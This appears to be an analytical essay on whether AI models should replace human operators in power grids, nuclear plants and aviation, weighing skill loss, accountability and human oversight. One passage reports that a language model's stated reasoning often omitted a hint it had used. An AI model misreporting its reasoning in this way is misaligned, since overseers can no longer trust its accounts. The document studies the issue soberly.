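Bainbridge worried that automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. Trainees usually learn on easy cases, which models take over first. They also pick up tacit knowledge by working beside senior colleagues.

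Robots have already reduced hands-on practice for trainee surgeons. In 2019 Matthew Beane, who had observed training at American teaching hospitals, reported that a senior surgeon using a robot needed little help, so trainees who would once have assisted mostly watched. The few who became good at robotic surgery had practised in ways their hospitals did not officially approve of, such as operating with little supervision.

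A company could easily miss this loss because its operators' average experience rises after it stops hiring. Suppose it has 60 operators with 30-year careers, two of whom retire each year. Fifteen years after it stops hiring, it has 30 operators, but their average experience has risen from 15 years to 22.5. The last of them retire 15 years later.

Simulators are the best answer to the loss of practice. They can give a trainee more emergencies in a month than a career would, and experienced airline pilots already qualify on new types of aircraft in simulators alone. But those pilots have flown other aircraft, and a trainee in a fully automated industry would have no comparable experience. Bainbridge thought that even a primitive simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a plant, but that training should also teach general strategies because nobody can simulate an unknown fault. The Norwegian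 results are mildly encouraging about learning alongside AI. But three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations after the AI was removed, so the trial could easily have missed a small loss of skill.

### Dependence on the model

An organisation that has lost its operators cannot easily take the work back, so it may have to accept the supplier raising its price, withdrawing the model or changing it for the worse. NATS had a mild version of the problem in 2023, when it needed its supplier's engineers to find the fault in its flight-plan system.

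Grids already depend on automatic protection, which is uncontroversial. *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools* (Svensson, Borell and Osvalder, 2026) reports a survey of 15 Nordic grid operators, who generally saw more automation as essential because supply has become so volatile. They also worried about its reliability and the skills they would need, partly because earlier tools had overloaded them. The sample is too small to represent the profession.

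Dependence on a device is less worrying when engineers understand it, can test it fully and can buy a replacement from another supplier. A protective relay usually meets these conditions. A large trained model probably meets none of them now, so an owner that relies on one gives up more than it did when it installed relays.

### Restoring cooling at Fukushima Daini

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami struck Fukushima Daini, a Japanese nuclear plant about 12 kilometres south of Fukushima Daiichi. Its four reactors shut down automatically. But nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown, and the plant normally passed this heat to the sea. The tsunami wrecked much of the equipment that did so, and three reactors could no longer pass their heat to the sea, according to Kawamura and Narabayashi's *Emergency Response at Fukushima Daini Nuclear Power Station*.

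The staff pumped water into the reactors by other routes while they repaired the cooling systems. The repairs required new pump motors and a way to power them. The motors came from a Toshiba factory and another nuclear plant, according to *Fukushima Nuclear Power Plant Accident and Thereafter*. Ranjay Gulati and two colleagues reported in 2014 that about 200 people laid some nine kilometres of heavy cable by hand in roughly a day.

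Before sending anyone outside, the plant's superintendent, Naohiro Masuda, wrote the size and frequency of the aftershocks on a whiteboard so that workers could judge the danger for themselves. He first gave priority to Unit 2 but switched to Unit 1 when it became more urgent. All the reactors reached cold shutdown within four days.

A model could have tracked the pressures and worked out which reactor was most urgent, perhaps better than exhausted people. But it could not have carried the cable, and workers might have been less willing to go out among the aftershocks on a model's instructions. Many of the people who carried the cable were engineers, maintenance staff and contractors, not control-room operators, so a company that replaced only its operators might keep most of these workers. It would still lose the people who knew the plant's day-to-day behaviour best.

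Luck also played a large part. TEPCO's *Chronology of Main Events at Fukushima Daini Nuclear Power Station Unit 1* records that one outside power line failed after the earthquake but another kept supplying the plant. Staff at Daiichi lost almost all their power and also improvised, using car batteries and fire engines, but three reactor cores still melted. Some of the response at Daini had been planned, since Japanese plants had prepared the alternative water routes years earlier.

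The industry has since built some of this into its planning. *Nuclear Emergency Management System reflecting Lessons Learned at Fukushima Daini NPS* identifies lessons in logistics and in revising plans as readings change. The American industry's safety organisation, INPO (2012), concluded that plants must also prepare for events beyond those they were designed to withstand. American plants bought portable pumps and generators, and the industry set up two depots that can send more to any plant.

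### Steering an airliner with its engines

The tail engine of United Airlines Flight 232, a DC-10, broke up over Iowa, and debris cut all three hydraulic systems. The pilots could no longer move the surfaces that steer the aircraft, but they still had one engine under each wing. The captain, Al Haynes, found that he could raise a dropping wing by adding power on that side and reducing it on the other. Denny Fitch, an off-duty instructor travelling as a passenger, then came forward and worked the two throttles.

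More power from the right engine pushed the nose to the left and lifted the right wing, so the aircraft turned left. More power from both engines raised the nose. But the aircraft responded slowly and kept climbing and diving in a cycle of about a minute, so Fitch had to correct each movement before it developed. The crew reached the airport at Sioux City, but the aircraft was far too fast, and a wing dropped just before touchdown. The aircraft broke up, and 184 of the 296 people on board survived.

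Fitch was unusually well prepared. After a Japan Airlines 747 lost all its hydraulics and crashed in 1985, killing 520 people, he had reportedly practised steering with the engines in a simulator.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the Sioux City crash, had other experienced DC-10 pilots attempt the same landing in a simulator. They could keep the aircraft in the air, but reaching a chosen point on the runway at a suitable speed was largely a matter of chance. The Board concluded that crews could not usefully train for such a landing. Haynes and Fitch saved many lives, but no airline could have counted on their performance.

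Software did much better. NASA engineers wrote a program that continually adjusts the engines to keep the aircraft on a path the pilot selects. It landed an F-15 fighter in 1993 and an MD-11, a close relative of the DC-10, in 1995, without using the normal control surfaces. No airline is known to have installed it. In 2003, after a missile destroyed the hydraulics of a DHL cargo aircraft over Baghdad, the crew had to steer with the engines by hand and landed safely.

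### Capturing improvisation before and after the event

Once people had shown that engines could steer an airliner, engineers could define the task, and they wrote a program that did it more reliably than any crew. Engineers could probably automate many other improvisations in the same way, so operators' past improvisations are weak evidence that machines could never do the same things.

Capturing an improvisation in advance is harder. The DC-10's designers regarded the loss of all three hydraulic systems as too unlikely to plan for, and anyone building a model on their assumptions would have had no reason to train it to steer with the throttles. Even after the Japanese crash, nobody installed the software in the four years before Sioux City.

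The builders of a task model could prepare it for failures whose causes they had not foreseen by disabling random combinations of controls in a flight simulator and letting it find out what still works. The model might well discover steering by thrust before any accident made it necessary. This works only if the simulator already contains the useful action. Any DC-10 simulator would have included the throttles, but a reactor simulator would probably not have included fetching a motor from a factory. A general-purpose agent might think of ordering one, but it would need broad permissions and people to install the motor.

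Famous improvisations are a biased sample, because people retell the successes. The psychologist James Reason argues in *Individual and Collective Mindfulness* that people's constant small adjustments keep imperfect systems safe, and *The ironies of human factors* (2025) calls human variability an indispensable asset. But Reason's chapter also describes a 2001 death at a Nottingham hospital in which such adjustments played a part. Staff put two drugs in one package, against local rules, because the patient often missed appointments and they wanted to treat him in a single visit. A doctor three days into his post agreed to supervise because nobody else seemed available. A drug meant for a vein was injected into the patient's spine. Nobody knows how often such departures from the rules help and how often they do harm.

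### Whose power to cut

Automatic load shedding deals with a sudden shortage of power. In a slower one, people decide how much to cut and where.

In February 2021 a winter storm disabled many power stations in Texas. ERCOT ordered cuts of up to 20,000 megawatts, and local utilities chose the circuits. They spared circuits that served hospitals and other critical users, so some nearly empty office buildings on those circuits stayed lit while people froze at home. They also cut power to gas installations that nobody had registered as critical, which left power stations with even less fuel. More than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power, some for days, and the state attributed 246 deaths to the storm.

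Choosing whose power to cut requires a judgement about what matters. Suppose a utility can disconnect 10,000 homes for one hour or 2,000 homes for five. Both options add up to 10,000 home-hours without power, so a model that minimises home-hours would score them equally. If the harm to each home grows with the square of the time without power, the first option scores 10,000 × 1² = 10,000 and the second 2,000 × 5² = 50,000. The second formula may be more accurate in freezing weather. Medical evidence can help estimate the harm, but it cannot settle how to weigh one person's danger against many people's inconvenience.

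A model could make such choices more fairly than people do. Regulators could debate the formula in public, and the model would apply it the same way to rich and poor districts. An operator in a hurry may follow habit. The Texas utilities' lists of critical users were already a kind of formula, and they had serious gaps.

The rule can stop serving its purpose, for example when an outage planned for an hour lasts three days or a hospital's own generator fails. A language model might detect this as well as a person would. But if it can change the priorities, it is deciding who stays warm, and the public has agreed only to the original rule. An operator who departs from the rule raises a similar problem, but the public can identify and question the operator.

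### Who has to answer for it

Engineers can rerun a program on the same data, change one reading and see whether its decision changes, which would be impossible with a person. A language model's own account of its reasons is less reliable than this kind of test. In 2025 Anthropic reported that the stated reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, since replaced by much stronger models, mentioned a planted hint in only about a quarter of the cases where the model had used one. People misreport their reasons too, like the fire officer who credited a sixth sense.

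The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the company behind it.

In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was partly to blame, because she had been looking away from the road. But Uber had assigned her to watch attentively for a rare failure, the kind of task that Bainbridge had called humanly impossible 35 years earlier.

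Elish's argument gives some support for replacing operators. An operator who cannot really control a system adds little safety and makes it easier for the owner to avoid blame. With no operator present, investigators would have to look at whoever chose, built and approved the model, if the law allowed it. Keeping operators does not settle who is responsible either, as the continuing dispute over the Iberian blackout shows.

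Replacement also removes people who can refuse an instruction while there is still time. Reason describes a nurse who, during an operation on a baby's heart, repeatedly told the surgeon that a swab was missing. He ignored her until, after ten minutes, she said she would pass him no more instruments. He then had to stop and look, and he found the swab pressing on an artery. Engineers could build a model that refuses dangerous instructions, but its owner could alter it if it refused too often. The owner could do this privately, but would have to overrule a room full of operators in front of witnesses.

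### What replacement gains

A program's performance does not decline through fatigue or inattention, though the benefit can be modest. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* covers about 17,600 colonoscopies and reports adenomas in 29.5% of those with AI and 27.3% of those without. The additional adenomas were mainly very small, and detection of advanced adenomas did not improve.

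That benefit came from giving a doctor help from AI, and a control room could similarly use a model to catch lapses or respond faster without dismissing anyone. Remote operation can also move people out of danger while they keep their authority, as Aker BP plans to do at Yggdrasil. Only replacement would cut wage costs, remove the delay while a person approves an action, and prevent operators from wrongly overruling the model. Preventing wrong overrides could be a large gain, as the accident at Three Mile Island showed.

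Whether the gains from replacing operators outweigh the losses depends on how much worse a rare disaster is than an ordinary mistake. Suppose a grid has 100 routine faults a year, and operators mishandle 1% of them while a model would mishandle 0.1%. Replacing the operators then prevents 0.9 mishandled faults a year. Suppose also that a new kind of emergency occurs once every 20 years, and that it ends in disaster 50% of the time with operators and 80% without them. Replacing them then adds 0.3/20 = 0.015 disasters a year. On these invented figures, replacement is safer unless a disaster does more than 60 times as much harm as a mishandled routine fault, which a national blackout could easily do. The result is very sensitive to the 50% and 80%, which nobody has measured.

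### Which losses are avoidable

Some losses follow from replacement however well a company carries it out, while training, staffing or design could prevent others.

| Loss | Does it follow from any replacement? | What could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Daily practice on the real system | Yes | Simulators and drills, which cover only known kinds of fault |
| Junior work that trains experts | Yes, in live operation | Paid training posts and simulated work |
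| Improvised repairs on site | No | Keeping field crews, spare parts and people who know the plant |
| Improvised control actions | Partly | Training models with many combinations of failed controls |
| Someone who can refuse an instruction at the time | Yes, among operators | An independent body that controls the model's limits |
| Someone to question and hold responsible afterwards | No | Full records and a legally responsible owner |
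| Public control over whose power to cut | No | Priorities that regulators debate and publish in advance |
| The ability to do without the supplier | No | Access to the model, a tested alternative and trained staff |

Several of these remedies require people who still know how to run the system. Bainbridge's last irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the greatest investment in operator training. A company that paid for this training could still say it had replaced human judgement, but it would lose much of the saving in wages. It would also have capable people on hand in an emergency and a strong reason to let them intervene.

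## Dividing decisions between operators and models

A company could avoid many of these losses by keeping its operators and having them work alongside a model. The model would handle familiar faults consistently, and the operators would step in when something strange happened. The outcome depends heavily on how the company divides decisions between them, because the model may fail in a new emergency and the operators may notice too late.

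### Sharing out one overload

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides control into four steps: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each step to a different degree. The paper recommends judging an arrangement first by its effects on people, including their workload, awareness, complacency and skill, and then by how reliable the automation is and how much harm its errors could do.

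Engineers often use a ten-level scale, which Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978, to describe how humans and computers share the choice of action. At level 1 the computer gives no help, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion only if the human approves. At level 6 it goes ahead unless the human vetoes the action within a set time. If the operator is busy with a telephone call, nothing happens at level 5, but the action goes ahead at level 6. Level 5 is safer where waiting does no harm, but waiting often does harm on a grid in trouble.

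Suppose a storm disconnects a power line at 14:00 and leaves a neighbouring line overloaded. The overloaded line heats up, expands and sags, and protective equipment will disconnect it at 14:20. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, call the latest useful moment to start an action its "Last Time To Decide":

last time to decide = deadline − time the action needs to take effect

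If changing the connections in a substation takes two minutes, the operator has until 14:18 to start. If a gas plant needs 15 minutes to raise its output, the operator has to call it by 14:05. The work before that moment could be shared out in several ways:

| Step | Mostly the operator | Shared | Mostly the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Reads the line loads and telephones the gas plant | The model collects the readings, and the operator asks about anything that instruments do not measure | The model collects the readings and filters out what it treats as irrelevant |
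| Diagnosing | Runs simulations to find out which line will trip next | The model forecasts the overload, and the operator checks the forecast | The model identifies the threatened line |
| Choosing | Picks an action from experience | The model offers three options, and the operator picks one | The model picks one and goes ahead at 14:17 unless the operator objects |
| Acting | Operates each circuit breaker | The operator approves a sequence, and software carries it out | Software operates the breakers at once |

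A company can pick a different column for each step. For example, the model could gather information and diagnose the problem, the operator could choose a response, and software could carry it out. The operator would then be nominally in charge but have only the model's account of the situation. If a maintenance crew has taken a breaker out of service and the model has no record of it, all three options the operator is given may be unworkable. An operator who makes the final choice therefore needs some information that does not come through the model, as each of the two controllers at Shannon does.

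Other industries divide the steps differently. Mussi and colleagues describe railway companies exploring software that reschedules trains by itself while supervisors adjust its priorities, as well as systems in which people and software check each other's proposals. In European air traffic control, supervisors still decide for themselves when to split a busy sector in two.

### Trials in simulated control rooms

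In the formaldehyde-plant experiment, AI suggestions helped people with two easier faults but made little difference during a flood of alarms. *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) looks more closely at 47 participants who used the same simulated plant. All had written procedures on screen, and about half also had a box that named the likely cause of a fault, listed the steps to take and gave an exact control setting. Everyone faced three faults, in sessions of 15 to 18 minutes.

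The people with AI reacted faster, set the controls closer to the manual's values and reported a lighter workload. They recovered the plant about as often as those without it, but scored lower on awareness of the situation, although awareness rose according to the paper's abstract. Their overall performance score was also lower, but this is hard to interpret because the paper gives two definitions of the score. One is based on recovery time, which was shorter with AI, and the other on how correctly people stabilised the plant. The results are averages over all three faults, so a benefit in one could hide a loss in another.

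Lower awareness does little harm while the advice is good. Abbas and colleagues treated the AI's suggestions as the best possible response, so their experiment could not show whether participants would have caught a bad one. A company would want to know this above all before relying on its operators as a backup.

*Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes how people behaved during the wider experiment. Many participants who had the AI preferred the written procedures. Some turned to the AI only when they were running out of time, and several did not immediately notice its suggestions. When the AI and the procedures seemed to conflict, people stopped using the AI. During the hardest fault, a supervisor told participants to concentrate only on the reactor alarm, but none did. One person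 pressed the emergency shutdown button by mistake because it was the same blue as the button for closing a window.

Most of these participants were master's students with an hour's training, so professionals would probably do better. Abbas and colleagues also cite a nuclear experiment with 32 graduate students, in which a support system cut both errors and decision time by 25%. Decision support can evidently help people find the right procedure, but these trials provide much less evidence about emergencies for which neither the procedures nor the model has an answer.

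### When a person makes the model worse

The largest body of evidence on pairing people with AI comes from outside control rooms. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments testing people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Combinations often fell short in decision tasks but were more promising in tasks that involved creating something, according to MIT Sloan (2024), the business school where two of the three researchers work.

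Whether people and AI did better together than alone depended on which of them was better at the task. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds in photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time, AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. People who are good at a task are probably also better at recognising when the AI is wrong.

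All these studies appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so the AI in them is old. Comparing the combination with the better of the person or the model alone is also demanding, because a company can choose the better one in advance only if it knows which that is, and nobody knows this for rare emergencies. But the finding undermines the idea that adding a person to a model can only help.

Some simple arithmetic explains why. Let *m* be the share of the model's decisions that are wrong. Let *b* be the chance that the operator overrules a good decision and replaces it with a bad one, and *c* the chance that the operator replaces a bad decision with a good one. The pair is then right with probability

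(1 − *m*) × (1 − *b*) + *m* × *c*

For routine faults, the model's error rate, *m*, might be 1%. If the operator wrongly changes 2% of the model's good decisions and corrects half of the bad ones, the pair is right 97.5% of the time, compared with 99% for the model alone, so adding the operator more than doubles the failures. In a new kind of emergency, *m* might be 50%, and the same operator would raise the success rate from 50% to 74%. If the operator could correct only a tenth of the bad decisions, the success rate would be 54%.

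The ideal operator rarely overrules the model on familiar faults but readily does so on unfamiliar ones. This requires recognising which kind of fault it is, which is harder when the model presents both with equal confidence.

### Over-reliance and late takeover

Over-reliance means accepting automated advice without enough checking. In an experiment that Linda Skitka and two colleagues published in 1999, students monitored a simulated flight, some with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students using it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When the aid recommended something that the instruments showed to be wrong, students followed it about 65% of the time, although the researchers had told them the instruments were reliable.

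Experience only partly protects people from being misled by incorrect AI suggestions. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced group graded 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced group's accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

Better models may make checking harder. Suppose an operator has to approve 200 proposals a shift and one in 1,000 is wrong, so that a bad one appears about every five shifts. If the model improves until only one in 10,000 is wrong, the operator sees a bad proposal about every 50 shifts and approves about 10,000 in between. Approving them would easily become a habit. The improved model is still much safer overall, but the operator's approval adds less to that safety.

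Taking over from an automated system is a different problem from checking its output. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected while the aircraft was still flying normally. One of the pilots pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift, and the crew did not recognise the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. The pilots were trained and were warned immediately that they had control, but they could not work out what was happening in the time they had.

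Operators in a control room may need ten minutes to observe, understand and act correctly in a crisis, according to an estimate in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight* (Johnsen and Park, 2025). The estimate is only a rough guide because it draws on accidents, interviews and workshops rather than a timed experiment. Nuclear designers allow more time; under British safety principles, plants should need no operator action for about the first 30 minutes after a fault that requires protection.

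In the overload example, a ten-minute delay in involving the operator would matter. An operator who starts work on the problem at 14:00 acts at about 14:10, too late to call the gas plant but in time to change the substation. If the model works on the problem until 14:10 and only then asks for help, the operator is ready at 14:20, when the line trips. By then it is too late to act, even though the operator has full authority and the controls work.

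An operator who intervenes only in emergencies can become a backup in name only, unlikely to save the system. To be an effective backup, the operator has to notice the failure, understand it from information the model has not distorted, know an alternative, have the skill to carry it out, and start before it is too late. Several of these abilities, especially the skill, decline when the operator spends quiet shifts waiting for the model to fail.

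### Designs that try to keep the operator useful

GridOptions is a decision-support tool for TenneT, the Dutch grid company. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) calls it the first AI-based tool of this kind that a transmission company has deployed in its control room. A conventional assistant recommends one action, which the operator accepts or rejects. GridOptions searches for several good but different switching plans and gives evidence for and against each. Its designers hope that operators who have to weigh the evidence will neither follow the software blindly nor ignore it.

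Leyli-abadi and colleagues say that the tool reduces both problems, but they give no figures, and one of them, Jan Viebahn of TenneT, led the 2024 paper that introduced GridOptions. Vaccaro and colleagues found that adding explanations to an AI's answer made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. Evidence against an option is more useful than a justification of it, so GridOptions could well do better, but someone needs to measure this. The tool deals with overloads expected the next day, so its use at TenneT is evidence about planning, when operators have time to read the arguments.

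*Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) describes a demonstration of a real-time assistant that starts searching for switching actions once the grid is in an unsafe state. It offers the operator several options, forecasts their effects, and checks whether the grid could then survive another failure. The operator makes the final decision.

Another way to reduce over-reliance is to have people decide for themselves before they see the AI's answer. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and similar methods in 2021 with online volunteers who were choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Volunteers using these methods followed wrong advice less often than those who received an answer with an explanation, but they liked the methods less. Deciding first would also take a grid operator time, so this suits planning better than emergencies.

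Researchers disagree about who should take charge when an operator is struggling. Abbas and colleagues propose a program that uses the plant's logs to estimate whether the operator is likely to fail and, if so, suggests that the system take over some of the work. In *NuHF-Claw*, Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026) describe a nuclear control-room assistant that also estimates the operator's workload and chance of error. When the estimated risk passes a threshold, their software restricts the assistant and requires human approval. It may therefore hand a decision to the operator when it considers the operator most likely to err.

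Each approach makes sense for some failures. An overloaded operator facing a familiar fault should probably let the model help. If the risk is high because the situation is new to the model, human approval is safer, but only if the operator has the time and attention to give it properly. A single risk score cannot distinguish these cases. Xiao and colleagues have tested their assistant on a reactor simulator, not in a working plant.

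Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, propose matching the kind of oversight to the job. They write mainly about embodied AI, meaning robots and other AI systems that act physically, but apply the scheme to infrastructure generally. It has four modes:

- *Human out of the loop.* The system acts alone within fixed limits, for example to balance a grid within milliseconds.
- *Human on the loop.* The system acts alone while a person watches and can interrupt it. Sharma and Pursiainen suggest this for steady operation and for predicting maintenance needs.
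- *Human in the loop.* The system needs a person's approval before acting, for example when it restores service after a failure.
- *Human in command.* People set the goals, limits and priorities, especially in a crisis that nobody expected.

This division is more sensible than picking one level of automation for everything, and it leaves the fastest work with the systems that already do it. Its weak point is the transition between phases. Some person or system has to notice that steady operation has turned into an unexpected crisis, and the model may be failing because it has not detected the change. The people who take command would also face the hardest decisions after long periods of monitoring. Sharma and Pursiainen accept that stress and overload impair human judgement too, and they call for substantial investment in exercises and simulator training. They report no trial of their proposed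 scheme.

An older idea, suggested by Bainbridge, is for operators to take manual control for a short period in every shift. Airlines already do something similar, and in 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged them to have pilots fly by hand when conditions allowed. The airline pilots whom Casner and colleagues tested had mostly kept their handling skills but were worse at keeping track of the flight. A control room should therefore probably give its operators practice at diagnosis as well as switching. For example, operators could work one shift a week with the model's suggestions hidden, then compare their decisions with the model's.

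The company could also use such shifts to measure regularly how well its people do without the model. But the public would bear the risk of any mistakes the model would have prevented, so a cautious company would start with quiet days, when there is least to learn. Of these designs, only GridOptions and manual running are in regular use, and no published record shows that either makes operators better at rescuing a failing system.

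### European and American rules

The European Union's AI Act does not prohibit fully automated infrastructure, as Sharma and Pursiainen point out, but it sets conditions for "high-risk" systems. Under Annex III, these include AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or supplies of water, gas, heating or electricity. Air traffic control is not on the list. The preamble describes these safety components as systems that protect people or equipment but are not needed for the infrastructure to function. By that description, a model that ran a grid every day might not count, though the definition in the Act itself is broader.

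Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. As far as appropriate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, overrule it and stop it. Article 26 requires companies that use the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed these duties for infrastructure from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

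Under Part 50, the traditional framework in American nuclear regulation, a plant with one running reactor needs at least two operators and two senior operators on every shift. The NRC licenses each of them, and one must be at the controls whenever the reactor is running.

Part 53, a new framework for licensing reactors, took effect on 29 April 2026, according to the American Nuclear Society. It is optional, and Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) notes that the older routes remain open. Part 53 relaxes the operator rules for "self-reliant-mitigation facilities", which Perkins Coie, a law firm, describes as plants whose designs meet the safety criteria without relying on human action to limit an accident. These plants can use "generally licensed reactor operators", who work under a general licence rather than individual ones. Orrick's *NRC Issues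 New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) says this reduces the need to license operators for a specific site.

These plants still have operators. The argument for easing the rules is that the reactor stays safe when nobody intervenes, for example because natural circulation carries away the heat. It does not depend on whether an AI system can diagnose an accident as well as a crew, so it is not an argument for replacing human judgement with a model.

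The NRC went further on 1 May 2026, when it published a proposed rule, Part 57, for microreactors and other designs whose accidents would have limited consequences. Pillsbury (2026), another law firm, reports that the NRC asked for comments by 15 June. According to the NRC's summary, applicants could include features for off-site or autonomous operation. POWER Magazine reports that a single licensed operator might be able to oversee a whole fleet. Again, the main justification is that the worst possible accident would be small. This reasoning would not apply to a national grid, which has no equivalent of a small reactor that can safely be left to cool.

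### Whether a duty of oversight gives real control

Johnsen and Park distinguish human oversight, which they take the EU rules to require, from meaningful human control. Oversight means people can monitor a system and intervene. Meaningful control means people with normal human abilities and limits can control it well enough to avoid accidents. In the overload example, a company could provide screens, a stop button and a trained supervisor for the grid, but the supervisor would still be too late if the model's request for help came at 14:10.

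An operator who stops a model halfway through rearranging an overloaded grid may be left with a worse grid than either the operator's plan or the model's would have produced, and with the same deadline for fixing it. Stopping a train or a sorting machine, by contrast, usually makes it safe.

In 2022 Ben Green, who studies technology and public policy at the University of Michigan, reviewed 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly could not provide the oversight the policies expected, and that the requirement could make a flawed algorithm look acceptable and shift the blame to its overseers. Infrastructure operators have more training and clearer feedback than many of the officials he considered, but his conclusion fits the experiments on over-reliance. Article 14's instruction to remain aware of over-reliance seems unlikely to prevent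 much of it.

Article 26 of the law gives operators a basis for demanding training and authority, and the law also requires suppliers to build in a way to intervene. Technical standards could add detail. Sharma and Pursiainen cite one from 2024 on controlling AI systems, which covers whether people can observe a system's state and take control in time. Nuclear regulation comes closer to testing what people can actually do, because American designers have long had to try out new control rooms with crews in simulators.

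Regulators could extend such trials to operators who work with a model. Trainers would slip wrong recommendations into simulator sessions without warning and count how many the operators corrected before the deadline for deciding. By the 3/*n* rule, 30 corrections out of 30 would support a miss rate below about 10%, at least for the kinds of error tested. The trainers could also run the same faults with the model alone and the operators alone, to see whether the pair did better than either. Article 14 sets no such pass mark, so a company could comply with it without knowing how often its operators would catch a serious mistake.
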